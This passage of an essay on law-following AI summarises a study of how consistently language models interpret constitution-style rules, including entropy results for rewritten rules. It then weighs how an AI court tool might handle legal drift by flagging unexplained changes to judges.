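Following the law also requires interpreting it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested whether methods from law make models' interpretations more consistent. Instead of statutes, the study used 56 rules adapted from the 2023 version of Claude's constitution. Five models judged whether chatbot replies complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

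They then took the five most disputed rules and tested 12 instructions for reading them on 5,000 conversations, giving all five models the same instruction each time. One instruction was to read the rule narrowly, another was to read it broadly, and the other ten came from the traditional canons courts use to interpret statutes. For each rule, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models got no instruction. Most of the instructions reduced disagreement on some rules, but only a few helped on others.

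In another experiment, He and colleagues had AI rewrite five rules to make them clearer. A single model applied each version under all 12 instructions, and they measured its disagreement with itself by entropy. If a share *p* of the readings finds that a reply complies, the entropy is:

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This is 0 when all 12 readings agree and 1 when they split evenly. A split of 11 to 1 gives about 0.41. The rewriting reduced the average a great deal, as three of the five rules show:

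| Original rule (shortened) | Rewritten rule (shortened) | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture | Do not promote or condone torture | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy and property rights | Do not infringe anyone's privacy or property rights | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |

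Most of the seven people who reviewed the new versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the old rule required a chatbot to oppose torture, so a chatbot that says nothing about torture arguably breaks it, while clearly obeying the new rule. Part of the gain in consistency may therefore have come from requiring less. An agency that rewrote its regulations this way could weaken a protection without anyone deciding to.

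He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent readings may not match what the rule's author intended. Adding an instruction to a prompt takes almost no effort, but if every court's tool interpreted "reasonable" narrowly, the tools could all arrive at 45 days, and there would be no disagreement to prompt a higher court to step in.

### Following a drifted law

The main objection to law-following AI as a remedy for drift is that it would follow the law as it drifts. Suppose the tool in Ana's town had followed the law faithfully from the start. By the fifth year, courts were treating 45 days as reasonable notice, so the tool would have applied 45 days. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* counts it as an advantage that the target of alignment updates "automatically" when legislators amend the law or courts reinterpret it. But the same mechanism would pass on changes that nobody had decided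 to make. The paper also warns that AI systems that never contest entrenched interpretations would create new problems.

Tying the tool to the original reading would be a poor solution because the tool would ignore new readings that a high court had openly adopted, as in the Persons Case.

A better design would have the tool trace the source of each change. It could use the old human average of 60 days as a reference point and depart from it only if it could cite a statute or a higher court's ruling on the question. Otherwise it would alert the judge that notice periods had become shorter and that it had found no decision to shorten them. The judge could still choose 45 days, but would have to do so knowingly and give reasons, which a party could challenge on appeal.

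Someone would have to maintain the reference points and the list of authorised changes. Judges might get so many warnings that they stopped reading them. The design could also slow the useful changes that trial judges make case by case before any higher court rules on them. It would also miss policy drift. For example, the tool would not have flagged the American asset limit for Supplemental Security Income, because neither the text nor its reading had changed.
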